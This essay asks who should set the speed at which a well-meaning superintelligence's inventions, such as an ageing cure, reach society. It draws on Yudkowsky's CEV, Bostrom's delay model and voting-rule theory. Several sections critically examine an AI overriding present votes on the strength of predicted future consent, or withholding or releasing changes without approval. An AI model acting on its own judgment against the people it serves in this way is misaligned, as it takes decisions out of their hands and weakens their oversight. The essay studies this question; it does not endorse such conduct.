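# Who decides how fast the world changes under a superintelligence

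## Superintelligence, deliberation and the speed of change

A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field, including planning and persuasion. None exists yet. Suppose engineers build one that means well, and within a few years it can offer people a century's worth of inventions. One of the first is a treatment that halts ageing. It requires new laws on pensions, inheritance and life sentences for prisoners who will not grow old, and the people the AI serves need years to settle each law. Before their parliament has finished with pensions, the AI has dozens more equally important inventions ready.

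Someone or something must then set the speed at which these changes arrive, and the problem is who should have that authority. The usual worry about advanced AI, that it might turn against people, does not arise in this scenario because nobody is hostile and the AI works as its makers hoped. If the AI sets the speed, it makes a major decision on people's behalf, even if it only waits or asks. If people set it, they must first agree on who decides and how long the decision may take.

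"The speed of change" can mean how fast people or machines invent things, how fast a society decides about them, or how fast they take effect. Invention can run ahead of the other two, as it did during the Covid-19 pandemic. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, point out that a key US meeting on emergency authorisation of the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine took place almost a month after the company had announced its final trial results. One possible reason is that the Food and Drug Administration must give at least 15 calendar days' public notice of such meetings. The vaccine already existed, but its effect on people's lives had to wait for the decision.

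Pace, in the strict sense, is the rate at which changes take effect in people's lives. It is distinct from the rate of invention and from the proposal rate, which is the number of changes that come up for decision in a given period. Ratification is a binding human decision, by vote, law or court, that accepts or rejects a proposed change. An AI might invent a great deal and propose very little. Changes can also take effect faster than people ratify them if they need nobody's permission. A good deal of technology has always spread this way, including the smartphone.

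Paternalism means interfering with people's choices without their consent and for their own good. An AI that releases the ageing treatment against the result of a vote, because it expects the voters to be glad of it later, is just as paternalistic as one that withholds the treatment because it judges people unready.

The public dispute in 2026 over how fast companies should build AI is separate from the question of how fast a finished superintelligence changes the world.

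### A century in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue in some detail that a century of inventions could arrive within a decade. They begin by imagining everything that people discovered, built and argued for between 1925 and 2025 squeezed into the ten years after 1925. On that timeline, astronauts walk on the moon in mid-1929. About 200 days separate the discovery of nuclear fission from the first test of an atomic bomb. The Second World War begins and ends within about seven months. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has twenty minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that a 24-hour limit would have led them to take a quite different and far riskier course.

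If everything sped up together, including thought and argument, history would run as before but finish sooner. The harm comes when technology speeds up but human brains, conversations and official timetables do not. To people, this looks like everything human slowing down. The paper illustrates this by restating the experiment so that the twentieth century keeps its normal length, but each person is awake for only one hour and forty minutes a day.

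They expect such a decade because of how fast total research effort could grow. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year worldwide, while they estimate that research effort from AI systems grows at least 25-fold a year. Each year, companies have about 2.5 times as much computing power for running models, and a model of given ability becomes about ten times cheaper to run. This growth has little effect on total research effort while AI does only a small share of the world's research. Once AI does as much as human researchers do, total effort begins to grow at close to the AI rate.

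MacAskill and Moorhouse use a standard economic model of invention to estimate how much research effort would have to grow to fit a century of progress into a decade. The model assumes that each further advance in a field takes more effort than the last, and that researchers working in parallel partly get in each other's way. Under these assumptions, total research effort must grow about 600-fold over the ten years, nearly doubling every year. In their conservative scenario, training runs have stopped growing by the time AI matches human researchers, and AI does not set off a self-sustaining loop of improvements to its own software. Effort still grows fivefold a year, or roughly ten-million-fold over ten years.

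Research requires more than thinking, though. A drug trial can't go faster than patients' bodies respond, and laboratories need equipment. To account for this, the paper raises its requirement to a 10,000-fold increase, which the conservative scenario still exceeds by a factor of a thousand. It also argues that a huge supply of thought would go into choosing the most informative experiments, that simulation can replace some physical tests, and that overall progress is an average, so fast fields can make up for slow ones. It concludes that a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not, provided that nobody agrees to slow down.

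The margin looks enormous, but it depends on AI first matching human researchers at nearly all of the thinking that research needs. The paper forecasts this within two decades, though it has less direct evidence for this step than for any other. Its allowance for physical bottlenecks is also assumed rather than measured. An average across fields can also overstate the change in daily life. If mathematics and computer science supply a century of progress while medicine stands still, that century might change hospitals and kitchens less than the twentieth did. For rapid invention to produce a rapid pace of change, the paper's argument needs a further development, the "industrial explosion", in which robots build the factories that build more robots and human labour no longer limits industry.

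MacAskill and Moorhouse do not expect decision-making to speed up to the same degree. They expect AI advisers to help, perhaps a good deal, but they think good decisions will still have to wait for human brains and institutional schedules. They claim only that people would struggle to keep up with fast progress, not that it is worse than slow progress. Even if a well-meaning superintelligence could fit a century of progress into a decade, whether it should do so is a separate question.

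### What AI already does in AI research

By late 2026, some measurements supported the first part of this argument, that AI will take over research work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October the company's AI agents completed on their own 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The rate varied widely by type of task, with 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. OpenAI cautions that part of the rise may also reflect a change in which tasks researchers choose to hand over, as Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad* (2026) relays. At Anthropic, OpenAI's rival, the AI model Claude "led" 26% of research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*.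 Leading here means completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude did not work without human involvement in any area that Anthropic measured.

These companies are assessing their own products. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, says the evidence on automated AI research comes almost entirely from patchy, voluntary releases by companies. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has carried out the only substantial outside review of Anthropic. According to Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* (2026), METR saw internal data, interviewed staff and concluded that the company was advancing about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so the public has to take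 METR's judgement largely on trust.

Anthropic's agents spend around 80% of their session time waiting for human input, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs*. Some of this may only mean that people do not mind leaving an agent idle. But it is consistent with The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, which reports that human review became the constraint as Claude wrote more of the company's code. Anthropic called this an instance of Amdahl's law, the rule from computer engineering that speeding up one part of a process helps only until the next slowest part limits the whole.

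The same rule applies to the speeds of invention, decision and spread. If a change takes ten years to invent, four to decide on and six to spread, it takes twenty years in total. An AI that cuts invention and spread to almost nothing still leaves the four years of deciding, so the whole process runs at most five times faster. To speed it up further, the AI must shorten the deciding or skip it.

### What people would want if they knew more

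Skipping the decision would be easier to defend if the AI already knew the outcome. This idea is close to Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) about what a well-meaning superintelligence should try to do.

Yudkowsky begins with a man called Fred and two boxes, one of which holds a diamond. Fred wants the diamond, guesses that it is in box A, and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is for A, but in a clear sense he wants B, and Yudkowsky calls this his volition. We can work it out in one step of extrapolation, by adding the missing fact and seeing what Fred would choose. Harder questions need more steps. Fred might have to learn for years before he could say what he wanted from a superintelligence.

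Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, applies the idea to everyone at once. The AI would act on what people would agree in wanting if they knew more, thought faster, were "more the people we wished we were" and had grown up farther together. It would estimate this by modelling people in as much detail as needed and looking for wishes that many of them share, hold strongly and do not contradict with other wishes of their own. Where humanity's future depends on decisions that people have yet to make, the AI should leave the options open and wait. Yudkowsky proposed separate rules for how much agreement different degrees of action would require.

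One of his stated aims was to "Keep humankind ultimately in charge of its own destiny", which he hoped to achieve gradually. He thought that people's votes are currently a poor guide to what they would want on reflection, but would become a better one as people grew wiser, until a direct vote could settle things. Until then, the AI would give some weight to a person's present choice, but could override it if that person's future self would predictably be horrified.

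This raises the question of paternalism, which Yudkowsky was wary of between humans. He thought people are bad at guessing what a friend would want and too fond of meddling in other lives "for their own good", so if the friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, that should settle the matter. He did not apply this rule to a superintelligence, whose guesses would be far better. A defender of CEV can say that the AI only carries out people's own will, but even an accurate prediction of consent is not consent, and someone overruled today has only the AI's word that she will later agree.

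Yudkowsky said on the first page of "Coherent Extrapolated Volition" (CEV) that the design was unfinished. He wrote that the text should last until late June 2004 before it became "dreadfully obsolete", then added a note that this had taken two days. He had confused a starting procedure, which asks humanity what arrangement it wants, with a permanent arrangement for people to live under. He now meant CEV as the starting procedure, and acknowledged that he might scrap it altogether the next year.

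### Slowly, but how slowly?

Yudkowsky imagined CEV as something like emergency first aid, followed by a breathing space in which humanity could grow up. He did not say how long that would last. His one piece of advice for people after the Singularity, by which he meant the arrival of smarter-than-human intelligence, was "Take it sloooow." He gave it in an exchange with a reader about whether people may ever affect one another without consent. He had once wanted to rule this out entirely, but had come to fear that doing so would also remove much of human nature. So he was warning against discarding parts of human life before anyone understands what they were for. He was also addressing humanity, and assuming that humanity would be in control.

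Yudkowsky returned to the subject in a later essay, *Amputation of Destiny*, about the science fiction of Iain M. Banks. In Banks's novels, superintelligent Minds run a rich and kindly civilisation called the Culture, whose human citizens live for about four hundred years and never become more intelligent. Yudkowsky objects that the Minds have replaced the humans as the main characters. He would rather see existing people grow up "at some eudaimonic rate of intelligence increase" and then decide for themselves what kind of galaxy to make. *Eudaimonic* comes from the Greek word for flourishing, so the rate is whatever speed of growth is good for the person.

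This rate is about the growth of minds, while the compressed century was about technology, but the two are connected. People who think faster and understand more could also settle their laws sooner, so the four years of deciding in the example above could shrink. That is some reason to let minds grow before the inventions arrive in large numbers, but it doesn't determine how long to hold the inventions back. The advice to go slowly and the phrase "eudaimonic rate" both leave open what the rate should be and who should choose it.

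There may be no single right rate of change. A reader who commented on *Amputation of Destiny* observed that it would vary from person to person, and that among six billion people somebody's would be "really really fast". That person would soon be as far above everyone else as the Minds are in Banks's novels. The commenter thought that CEV might include a rule against getting much smarter much faster than other people, but found it an odd moral stance to restrict one person's intelligence because another is not ready for it.

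## Why any speed the AI adopts is a choice made for people

Holding back the fastest minds for the sake of the slowest is a decision about speed, and so is letting the fastest move ahead. A well-meaning superintelligence faces the same choice with everything it could offer. The argument that it cannot avoid choosing is called the regress of pace.

1. The AI can bring about change at any rate from zero upward, so the actual rate depends on what it does.
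2. Every rate costs somebody something. Holding back withholds benefits from people who want them, and going ahead imposes changes on people who do not.
3. So whichever rate the AI adopts, it settles who bears which cost.
4. The AI can ask people to set the rate. To ask, it must choose whom to ask, by what deadline, and what happens in the meantime.
5. Each of those is again a choice about pace. The interim rule is a pace, the deadline fixes how long it lasts, and the choice of voters affects which pace wins.
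6. The AI can ask people about these choices too, but then premise 4 applies to the new question.
7. So at some point the AI must act on a list of voters, a deadline and an interim rule that nobody has approved.

Suppose the AI has the treatment for ageing ready. It asks the world's adults whether to release it, gives them a year to decide, and withholds it until then. An 88-year-old woman with a failing heart objects that a year's wait amounts to a no for her. A 17-year-old boy objects that the vote excludes the people who will live longest with the result. The AI could first hold a vote on the deadline and the voting age, but the woman would have to wait for that vote too.

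Yudkowsky noticed the same difficulty in designing an AI. Programmers who do not want to impose their own views might build it to work out what humanity wants, but they still have to pick the method, and different methods may lead to different futures. "The decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision," he wrote. An AI that calls a referendum is in the same position as his programmers, though he was not discussing speed. He didn't think the position was shameful. Small accidents, such as a bird chirping at the programmers' window, might also change the distant future, and he asked only that the programmers do their best "not to be jerks".

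The conclusion in step 7 is only that the AI's first action lacks approval. The action may still be good, and people may be able to approve or reverse it later. Premise 1 depends on the scenario. If human laboratories could make the treatment themselves, the rate would depend on them as well. If every plausible combination of deadline and voter list produced the same answer, the choice among them would matter much less than premise 5 suggests.

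### What a consultation costs

The United Nations estimates and projects deaths for every year to 2100. The latest edition is from 2024, and Our World in Data's *Number of deaths* (2024) gives July 2027 as the expected date of the next update. *How many people die and how many are born each year?*, a page that Ritchie and Mathieu (2023) keep up to date, puts deaths in 2025 at 63 million. Statistics Times' *World death and birth rate* (2024) lists the UN projections year by year, so readers can add up the deaths during a consultation of any length.

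A treatment for ageing would not prevent all deaths, since people would still die in accidents, wars and epidemics. In *Are we really doomed to grow old and die?*, Steele attributes over two-thirds of deaths to ageing because it is the main cause of cancer, heart disease and dementia. The table counts two-thirds of the deaths that would occur during consultations beginning in January 2027.

| Length of consultation | Deaths from all causes | Deaths from ageing |
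|---|---|---|
| One day | 177,000 | 118,000 |
| One year | 64.6 million | 43 million |
| Twenty years | 1.51 billion | 1.0 billion |

The figures in the last column are rough. Some people would be too ill for the treatment to save, which makes the figures too high. But the share of deaths due to ageing will probably grow as populations get older, which makes the twenty-year figure too low. The United Nations expects more than half of all deaths in the late 2050s to occur at age 80 or above, compared with 17% in 1995.

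Delaying a treatment by a day causes about as many extra deaths when it takes years to reach everyone as when it reaches everyone at once, so long as the whole schedule moves back a day. If factories need ten years to make enough doses and start a day later, every dose arrives a day later, and the extra deaths over the ten years add up to about one day's worth. The AI could avoid much of this by building the factories while people deliberate. But then people would be voting on a treatment that already fills the warehouses, which is different from voting on one that hasn't been made.

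### What a one-day rollout would do

Releasing the treatment to everyone in a single day would save the lives in the table, but no law would be ready for it. About 880 million people are 65 or older, based on the world population and age shares in INED's *All countries*. Many of them draw pensions from funds that expect to pay for a couple of decades. At 3% interest, a fund needs about €298,000 to pay someone €20,000 a year for twenty years and about €667,000 to pay it indefinitely, so its obligations to that person would more than double overnight. If the treatment also restored people's strength, many pensioners could go back to work and a higher pension age would solve most of the problem, but the funds would have to keep paying until a parliament passed that law.

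Families would also have to adjust, in ways that are harder to calculate. A man of 55 who expected to inherit his parents' house would have to make other plans. A couple who promised to stay together until death would have committed to many more years than they expected. The world's population would also grow faster. The UN projects about 69 million more births than deaths in 2026, and with two-thirds fewer deaths, the difference would be about 111 million.

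Offices held for life may be the hardest problem to fix if people live much longer. US Supreme Court judges serve for life, so a president who filled three of the nine seats could shape the court's rulings for centuries. A dictator who would have died at 80 could also stay in power. Legislators can repair a pension system later, at some expense, but people who hold office for life may be able to block attempts to change the system that keeps them there. People who die during a consultation cannot be brought back. Neither acting at once nor consulting first keeps every option open, so the AI cannot choose between them by the rule "do whatever is reversible".

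### Bostrom's estimate of the cost of delay

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) makes the fullest attempt to quantify the effects of waiting. He asks when to launch a superintelligence that might kill everyone but might also cure ageing, and compares the decision to risky surgery for a disease that is fatal if untreated. He counts only the interests of people now alive and leaves out what he calls arcane considerations, such as whether we live in a simulation or whether digital minds have moral status.

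In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. With superintelligence, their risk of dying stays at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, so they live about 1,400 years on average. If the only options are to launch now or never, launching raises life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below about 97%, because 3% of 1,400 years is roughly 40 years.

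The next model allows for waiting while safety research reduces the danger. Let *m*₀ be the yearly risk of death before launch (1/40), *m*₁ the risk after a successful launch (1/1,400), *p*₀ the chance of catastrophe if the launch happens today, and *r* the rate at which research reduces that chance. The wait that maximises expected years of life is

*t** = (1/*r*) × ln[ *p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁) ]

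If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best time to launch is now. With a 20% chance of catastrophe that falls by a tenth each year, the best wait is about eight months. If the chance starts at 50%, it is a little over nine years. Bostrom adds refinements such as a discount on future years, a better quality of life after launch and risk aversion. These change the dates, but long waits remain optimal only when the initial danger is very high and research reduces it at a moderate rate. In several versions the best plan, which Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to develop the technology quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment, because researchers learn most about safety once they have the real system to study.

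If a superintelligence is known to be well-meaning, *p*₀ is zero and so is the recommended wait. The average person then loses about 10 years of expected life for each year of delay, based on the global death rate of about 0.8% a year implied by the UN projections. The model's own figure of about 34 years is too high because the model applies the same 2.5% annual risk of death to everyone, when most people with 40 years left are in little danger of dying next year.

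But this counts only what people lose by waiting. In Bostrom's model, waiting reduces the danger from the AI. With the ageing treatment, it gives people time to argue, pass laws and get used to the idea, and the formula assigns no value to any of these. In the discussion beneath the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a reader objected that people also want to live in a world they understand, and the reply accepted that they do. The formula also leaves out consent, so it would give the same date whether or not people had agreed to the launch or even heard of it.

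Bostrom argues that people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and less time to wait, so they should generally prefer an earlier launch than people who are young and comfortable. The choice of whom to ask can therefore decide the answer, which bears directly on premise 4. He also describes how a delay might never end. If the people in charge of timing are always neither very old nor very sick, each group may have good reason to wait a few more decades, and then a new group takes over with its own reasons to wait. He thinks competition would normally prevent this, and worries more about a single dominant actor or an international body with wide discretion. A superintelligence that always consulted people who were neither very old nor very sick could also end up delaying forever.

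Another of his results suggests that different changes should happen at different speeds. Suppose people became confident that a therapy would cut the rate of age-related decline by 90% within five years. Waiting fifty years for superintelligence would then carry less risk of death than waiting ten years does now. Delaying the therapy itself would lead to many deaths, but once people had it, waiting for the AI's other inventions would also be less risky, so they could take much longer over those.

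Bostrom says his analysis in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* does not by itself support any policy, since nobody fully controls the timing and badly executed pauses could do harm. In his preface to the forum version, he adds that the analysis omits other important factors. Some readers have still taken it as a call to hurry, and Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. He objects because an AI might kill people, a danger that the case of a well-meaning AI excludes.

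### Influence and paternalism

The regress shows that the AI cannot avoid affecting people's lives through the speed it adopts, but this alone does not make its choice paternalistic. The philosopher Gerald Dworkin's entry "Paternalism" in the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* gives three conditions for paternalism: an act or omission interferes with someone's liberty or autonomy, that person has not consented, and the only motive is a belief that it will be good for them.

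An AI that withholds the ageing treatment because it thinks people would be miserable living for centuries meets all three conditions. If it withholds the treatment for a year to keep pension funds from collapsing, the 88-year-old woman may die because of the delay, but the AI is protecting other people from the effects of her choice rather than acting for her good. Her complaint that this is unfair to her would be serious, but it wouldn't be about paternalism. If the AI waits because a legislature told it to, it is acting out of obedience, and any paternalism is the legislature's.

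So the argument proves that the AI influences people, but it proves paternalism only when combined with facts about the AI's reasons. Still, a well-meaning AI's influence is more likely to be paternalistic than a human official's. A minister may delay a medicine to save money or please a lobby. An AI built to serve people's welfare will do most things because it believes they are good for someone, so it will often satisfy the third condition. Defending it against the charge of paternalism will then usually require showing that people consented or that the AI did not interfere with them.

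Consent is hard to obtain from a whole population. If 70% of voters choose to wait, the other 30% have not consented. Democracies often overrule minorities, and may have every right to, but their authority comes from a fair procedure, not from the minority's consent. Consent also requires people to understand what they are agreeing to. Yudkowsky thought that his proposed AI should neither argue with humanity nor display its reasoning, because people should invent their own philosophies and might otherwise come to rely on it for answers. That would protect their independence, but people who never hear why the AI recommends a given speed are poorly placed to consent to it.

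### Does holding back count as interference?

A pharmacist who decides not to open a shop in a village does not interfere with the villagers. By the same reasoning, an AI that declines to hand out a treatment might seem to leave people alone. This reasoning relies on the distinction between doing harm and allowing it. Philippa Foot's essay *Killing and Letting Die* separates starting or sustaining a harmful sequence of events from letting one already under way run its course. Most people think starting or sustaining the harm is harder to justify. If they are right, the AI should be more reluctant to bankrupt a pension fund than to let old people die of old age, and waiting looks like the safer course.

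We forgive people for allowing harm partly because they have limits. A rescuer can have to give up a great deal, somebody else might help, and no one can help everybody. None of this excuses a superintelligence that could prevent almost any harm with almost no sacrifice, when nobody else could. If it lets 118,000 people die in a day, it needs a stronger reason than that it did not cause their deaths.

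The distinction between doing harm and allowing it still matters. If the AI were as answerable for every harm it allows as for every harm it does, it would have reason to prevent every bad marriage and every climbing accident, and people would have very little left to decide. One reason to let some harms happen is that the lives belong to other people. That reason is strong when a climber wants to climb, but much weaker when the AI refuses the 88-year-old woman the treatment she asks for. So a very powerful AI can't use limited means as an excuse, but it still has a duty to respect people's own decisions, and that duty sometimes favours acting.

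It is also unclear whether an AI that withholds a treatment is harming people or only failing to help them. If human scientists had developed the treatment and the AI suppressed their results, it would plainly be harming the people who died without it. But if the laboratories had closed years ago because the AI did their work better, the AI would hold the only supply, and patients would have no other route to a cure partly because of what it did earlier. Withholding the treatment would then be closer to blocking their access to a cure than to declining to provide one.

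Yudkowsky built a related asymmetry into his early rules for coherent extrapolated volition. The AI would need less agreement to prevent something than to steer humanity towards a particular outcome, and it should "listen carefully for 'no'". He soon doubted that these rules belonged in the starting procedure, and they don't clearly settle whether the AI should release a treatment for ageing. Releasing it would steer humanity towards a particular future, but would also prevent deaths that many people would desperately want to prevent.

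### Today's pace as a baseline

Someone might reply that the AI could keep to the pace of change people already live with. It would then neither speed up change nor slow it down, so it would not be choosing for anyone.

But today's pace also comes from many decisions, including research budgets, patent laws and rules for drug approval, and hardly anyone voted on the overall result. Bostrom insists that "the baseline is not safe", because huge numbers of people die while things go on as they are. Yudkowsky lists growing old and dying among the "background rules" of present life and says that this is the opposite of what he would prefer. Once an agent can change a rule that no one chose, keeping that rule can become a choice.

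Keeping to today's pace is also hard to define. The pace was different in 1925 and may be different again by the time a superintelligence exists. Before the AI arrived, the treatment was decades away, so nobody had to withhold it. Once the treatment exists, keeping to the old schedule means withholding it for decades from people who ask for it.

People have saved, married and drafted laws on the assumption that the next thirty years will bring roughly as much change as the last thirty. Their reliance on today's pace is a good reason to give them warning and time to adapt, and it may justify a presumption against sudden jumps. But the AI has to weigh that reliance against the lives lost by waiting, because keeping today's pace is also a choice.

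Familiarity can also be a poor guide to whether a change is good. Yudkowsky imagines Americans of 1800 looking at the America of 2000. He thinks even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage, and some might have wondered whether abolition was a good idea if it led there. He asks whether the past should have a veto over the future. A vote today on whether to end ageing would give people alive now some of that power, and if it delayed the treatment, some people who might have come to welcome it would die before its release.

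### Unavoidable influence and deliberate steering

Even if the AI leaves the decision to people, it has to present the decision somehow. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler made a more general version of this argument in *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not an Oxymoron* (2003). They imagine a cafeteria director who knows that the order of the dishes affects what customers take. She could arrange them at random, guess what customers would have chosen anyway, or put the healthy food first, but she has to put them in some order. Sunstein and Thaler therefore see no sense in objecting to influence as such, and they favour arrangements that make people better off while leaving them free to choose something else.

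The AI is in the director's position. It must choose words to describe the ageing treatment, and clinics must either offer the treatment to everyone or wait for people to ask. Order, wording, defaults and deadlines make up what Sunstein and Thaler call choice architecture, and experiments show that they can change what people choose.

Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch reply in *To Nudge or Not to Nudge* (2010) that this does not justify deliberate steering. Something will always influence a choice, but that doesn't mean anyone has to exploit weaknesses in people's reasoning to get the choice they favour. Doing so reduces people's control over their own deliberation, even if it closes off no option, whereas giving them facts and arguments does not. On this view, an AI can acceptably influence people by telling them plainly what the treatment does, but not by setting the deadline a week after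 a famous actor's funeral so that grief leads them to agree.

The reply is convincing for human officials, who usually do not know exactly how an arrangement will turn out, but a superintelligence might know. Suppose it can predict that people will accept the treatment if they have six months to decide and reject it if they have two years. Whichever deadline it picks, it knows that it is also picking the result. It can still pick the deadline for reasons other than the result, which is the distinction Hausman and Welch care about. But people would have no easy way to tell whether it had done so, and the outcome would be the same either way. Its good intentions therefore do not return the decision to the voters. To return it, the AI must either let someone else set the deadline or draw one at random, and doing so is still its choice.

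### Help from outside humanity

Samantha Atkins put a different objection to Yudkowsky, who includes her question in his paper. She argued that however kindly the AI behaved, it would be a solution from outside, an "alien 'gift'" that fixed what humanity could not. She asked why humanity should not improve itself until it could solve its own problems. Her objection applies at any speed, because people would not be the ones making the changes.

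Yudkowsky answered that his AI would only provide a breathing space, and he denied that the help came from outside humanity. The AI's programmers and the donors to the Singularity Institute, the nonprofit where he worked, were human, and they intended the AI to fix things. He was willing to give them the moral responsibility for this and to say that humanity was solving its own problems, "if on a highly abstract level".

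This is a reasonable account of who deserves the credit, since we say that people cured a disease even when a machine found the drug. But it doesn't settle who has the authority to decide, because a few programmers and donors are not humanity, and the woman of 88 did not appoint them. Yudkowsky concedes that responsibility for specific choices would be hard to trace until people could vote on them directly. Someone who intended only that "a bunch of stuff gets fixed" has not made the specific choice between a one-year and a twenty-year consultation, on which about 970 million deaths from ageing depend.

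## Ways to end the regress of deciding who decides

The AI has to start with a list of voters, a deadline and an interim rule that nobody has approved. Several proposals try to make such a start acceptable. People might endorse the pace after living with it, or the AI might correctly predict what they would have chosen. It might take instructions from parliaments and courts that already have authority, or it might decide only until people are ready to take over. All of these leave the AI some power over the decision, but the amount varies widely.

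### A pace that people still want after living with it

Perhaps people can't tell what pace of change they want until they have tried it. Let *f*(*p*) be the pace that people want after living for some years at pace *p*, where today's pace is 1. If people who have lived at twice today's pace want three times today's pace, then *f*(2) = 3 and the AI should speed up. If they want to stay where they are, then *f*(2) = 2. A pace for which *f*(*p*) = *p* is called a fixed point. Choosing a fixed point seems to end the regress, because the people living at that pace want to keep it.

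But there may be more than one fixed point. Suppose that people who have only known change at less than five times today's pace want twice today's pace, because they still hope to follow one career and retire on one pension. People who have lived through faster change than that have given up such plans and want twenty times today's pace. Then both twice and twenty times today's pace are fixed points. An AI that does what people ask will settle at twice today's pace if it starts at today's pace, but at twenty times if it starts with a burst of inventions at six times today's pace. Either way, people get the pace they say they want, but the AI determined which pace they would want when it chose where to start.

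There may also be no fixed point. Suppose people living at a pace below five grow impatient and want twenty, while people living at five or above grow tired and want two. If every request is granted, the pace will alternate between twenty and two. This can happen only because people's wishes jump at five. If the pace people want changed without jumps as the pace they live at changed, and always stayed between one and twenty, then *f*(*p*) would equal *p* somewhere in that range. Nobody knows whether people's wishes change that smoothly.

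Asking people whether they endorse the pace they have lived at also leaves out those who died under it. If the AI withholds the treatment for ageing for twenty years, about a billion people will die of ageing before anyone asks the survivors whether the wait was worthwhile. The survivors may also endorse the pace mainly because they have built their lives around it. Asking people who have tried both paces would be fairer, but the AI would have to choose which pace they tried first, and the order might affect their answer.

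Economists have studied a similar regress that involves only one person. Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, considers someone who can take either $100 or a sum that depends on a hard calculation. For example, the sum might be $0 if a certain 500-digit number is prime and $200 if it isn't. He knows the rule but not what it implies. He could work it out on a calculator or buy a book of algorithms, but he may not know whether these would help or how much effort they would take. So he must decide how to decide, then how to make that decision, and so on.

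Lipman begins with the person's possible actions, adds every way of thinking about them, then every way of thinking about those, and so on. He asks whether this list is ever complete, meaning that it already includes every way of reducing the person's uncertainty about anything on it. An endless sequence of levels is generally not enough, because a plan that uses one new method from each level in turn does not belong to any single level, yet the person could follow it once all the levels exist. Lipman therefore uses transfinite numbers to add levels beyond that sequence. He proves that the list is eventually complete if there is some limit, possibly infinite, on how many aspects of the uncertainty one calculation can reveal. The person then picks whichever option looks best to him.

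The person doesn't have to think through this infinite series, because Lipman constructs it only to describe the person's choice. So an AI deciding how long to think about the right pace, or whether to ask people first, can coherently choose what looks best to it. But the result concerns one agent's view of its own options, and Lipman allows that view to be badly wrong. His proof gives an 88-year-old woman who wants the treatment now no reason to accept the AI's view of what is best.

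### Voting rules that survive their own vote

A group's voting rule can also be a fixed point, meaning that the group would not vote to replace the rule if it used that same rule to decide. *Choosing How to Choose* (Barbera and Jackson, 2000) describes a voting rule by the number of votes, *s*, that a change needs in order to pass. The rule is self-stable if, for every other possible number, fewer than *s* voters prefer that number to *s*. If a committee had to approve each of the AI's proposals, *s* would partly determine the pace of change, because a lower threshold lets more changes through.

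In their model, voters first choose the voting rule, when each knows only how likely she is to favour a future change. Each later learns whether she favours it, and the group votes. Each wants the rule that gives her the best chance of getting her way. In one of their examples, three members of a five-person committee have an even chance of favouring a change, member 4 has a 3/8 chance, and member 5 has a 3/16 chance. Members 1 to 3 prefer a threshold of two votes, member 4 prefers three, and member 5 prefers four. Member 5 prefers four because if exactly four people support a change, she is slightly more likely than not to be one of them, whereas if exactly three do, she probably isn't.

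| Votes needed now | Members with enough votes to change the rule | New threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | All five | 2 |
| 2 | Members 4 and 5 | 3 |
| 3 | Members 1, 2 and 3 | 2 |
| 4 | Members 1, 2, 3 and 4 | 3 |
| 5 | All five | 4 |

No threshold is stable, and the committee ends up switching between two and three. In another of their examples, eleven of sixteen voters will almost certainly favour a change and five will almost certainly oppose it. The thresholds 6, 12, 13 and 14 are all self-stable. At 6, the five opponents want a higher threshold but are one vote short, and at 12, the eleven supporters want a lower one but are also one vote short. So whoever sets the first threshold may determine how easily changes pass from then on, just as the opening pace decided between two and twenty.

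Many constitutions make it harder to change the rules than to pass ordinary laws. The published version of *Choosing How to Choose* (2004) proves that some stable combination of an ordinary rule and an amendment rule always exists, and calls it "dangerously simplistic" to use one rule for both purposes. An amendment rule weaker than the ordinary rule can also cause trouble. Until 2000, some Californian school taxes and bonds needed a two-thirds majority, but voters could change that requirement by a simple majority. Barbera and Jackson report that voters lowered it to 55% that year, with 53.4% in favour.

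If amending the rules takes four votes, the five-person committee stops switching. But thresholds of two and three are now both stable, so the committee keeps whichever it started with. A threshold of two can leave two members permanently unhappy, and a threshold of three can leave four, because three want it lower and one wants it higher. So a rule can be stable because it is hard to remove, even when most members want a different one. Barbera and Jackson say they want to predict which constitutions survive, not which are better.

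They also show that a self-stable rule always exists if the group excludes thresholds below a simple majority. In the five-person committee, that rule requires three votes. An AI that wanted a stable committee could therefore forbid any lower threshold, but it would have to do so before the committee had agreed to anything.

### Acting on predicted agreement

An AI that can predict what pace of change people would want after living at a given one doesn't need to make them live through it. It could start from today's pace, predict what pace people would ask for after some years of it, repeat the prediction from that new pace, and continue until the answer stops changing. In his plan for coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), Yudkowsky recommends this sort of procedure for judging wisdom. The AI can ask what definition of wisdom a person would choose if she knew more, then ask the wiser person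 she would become under that definition for a new one, and repeat. It can't start by asking what she would choose if she were wiser, because that question already requires a definition of wisdom. Yudkowsky writes that the order of evaluation can "iterate into a steady state" but cannot be recursive.

This avoids a circular definition, but the result can still depend on where the AI begins. In the example with two fixed points, an AI that starts its predictions from today's pace arrives at two, and one that starts from ten arrives at twenty. Yudkowsky expected that different starting designs for CEV might also lead to different end results, each best by its own standard. He suggested that the AI check whether one of the possible results obviously stands out. If several were satisfactory, his response was "okay. Whatever", as long as people ended up somewhere nice to live. That is reasonable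 when the differences are small, but the choice between two and twenty could determine whether hundreds of millions of people live to see the result.

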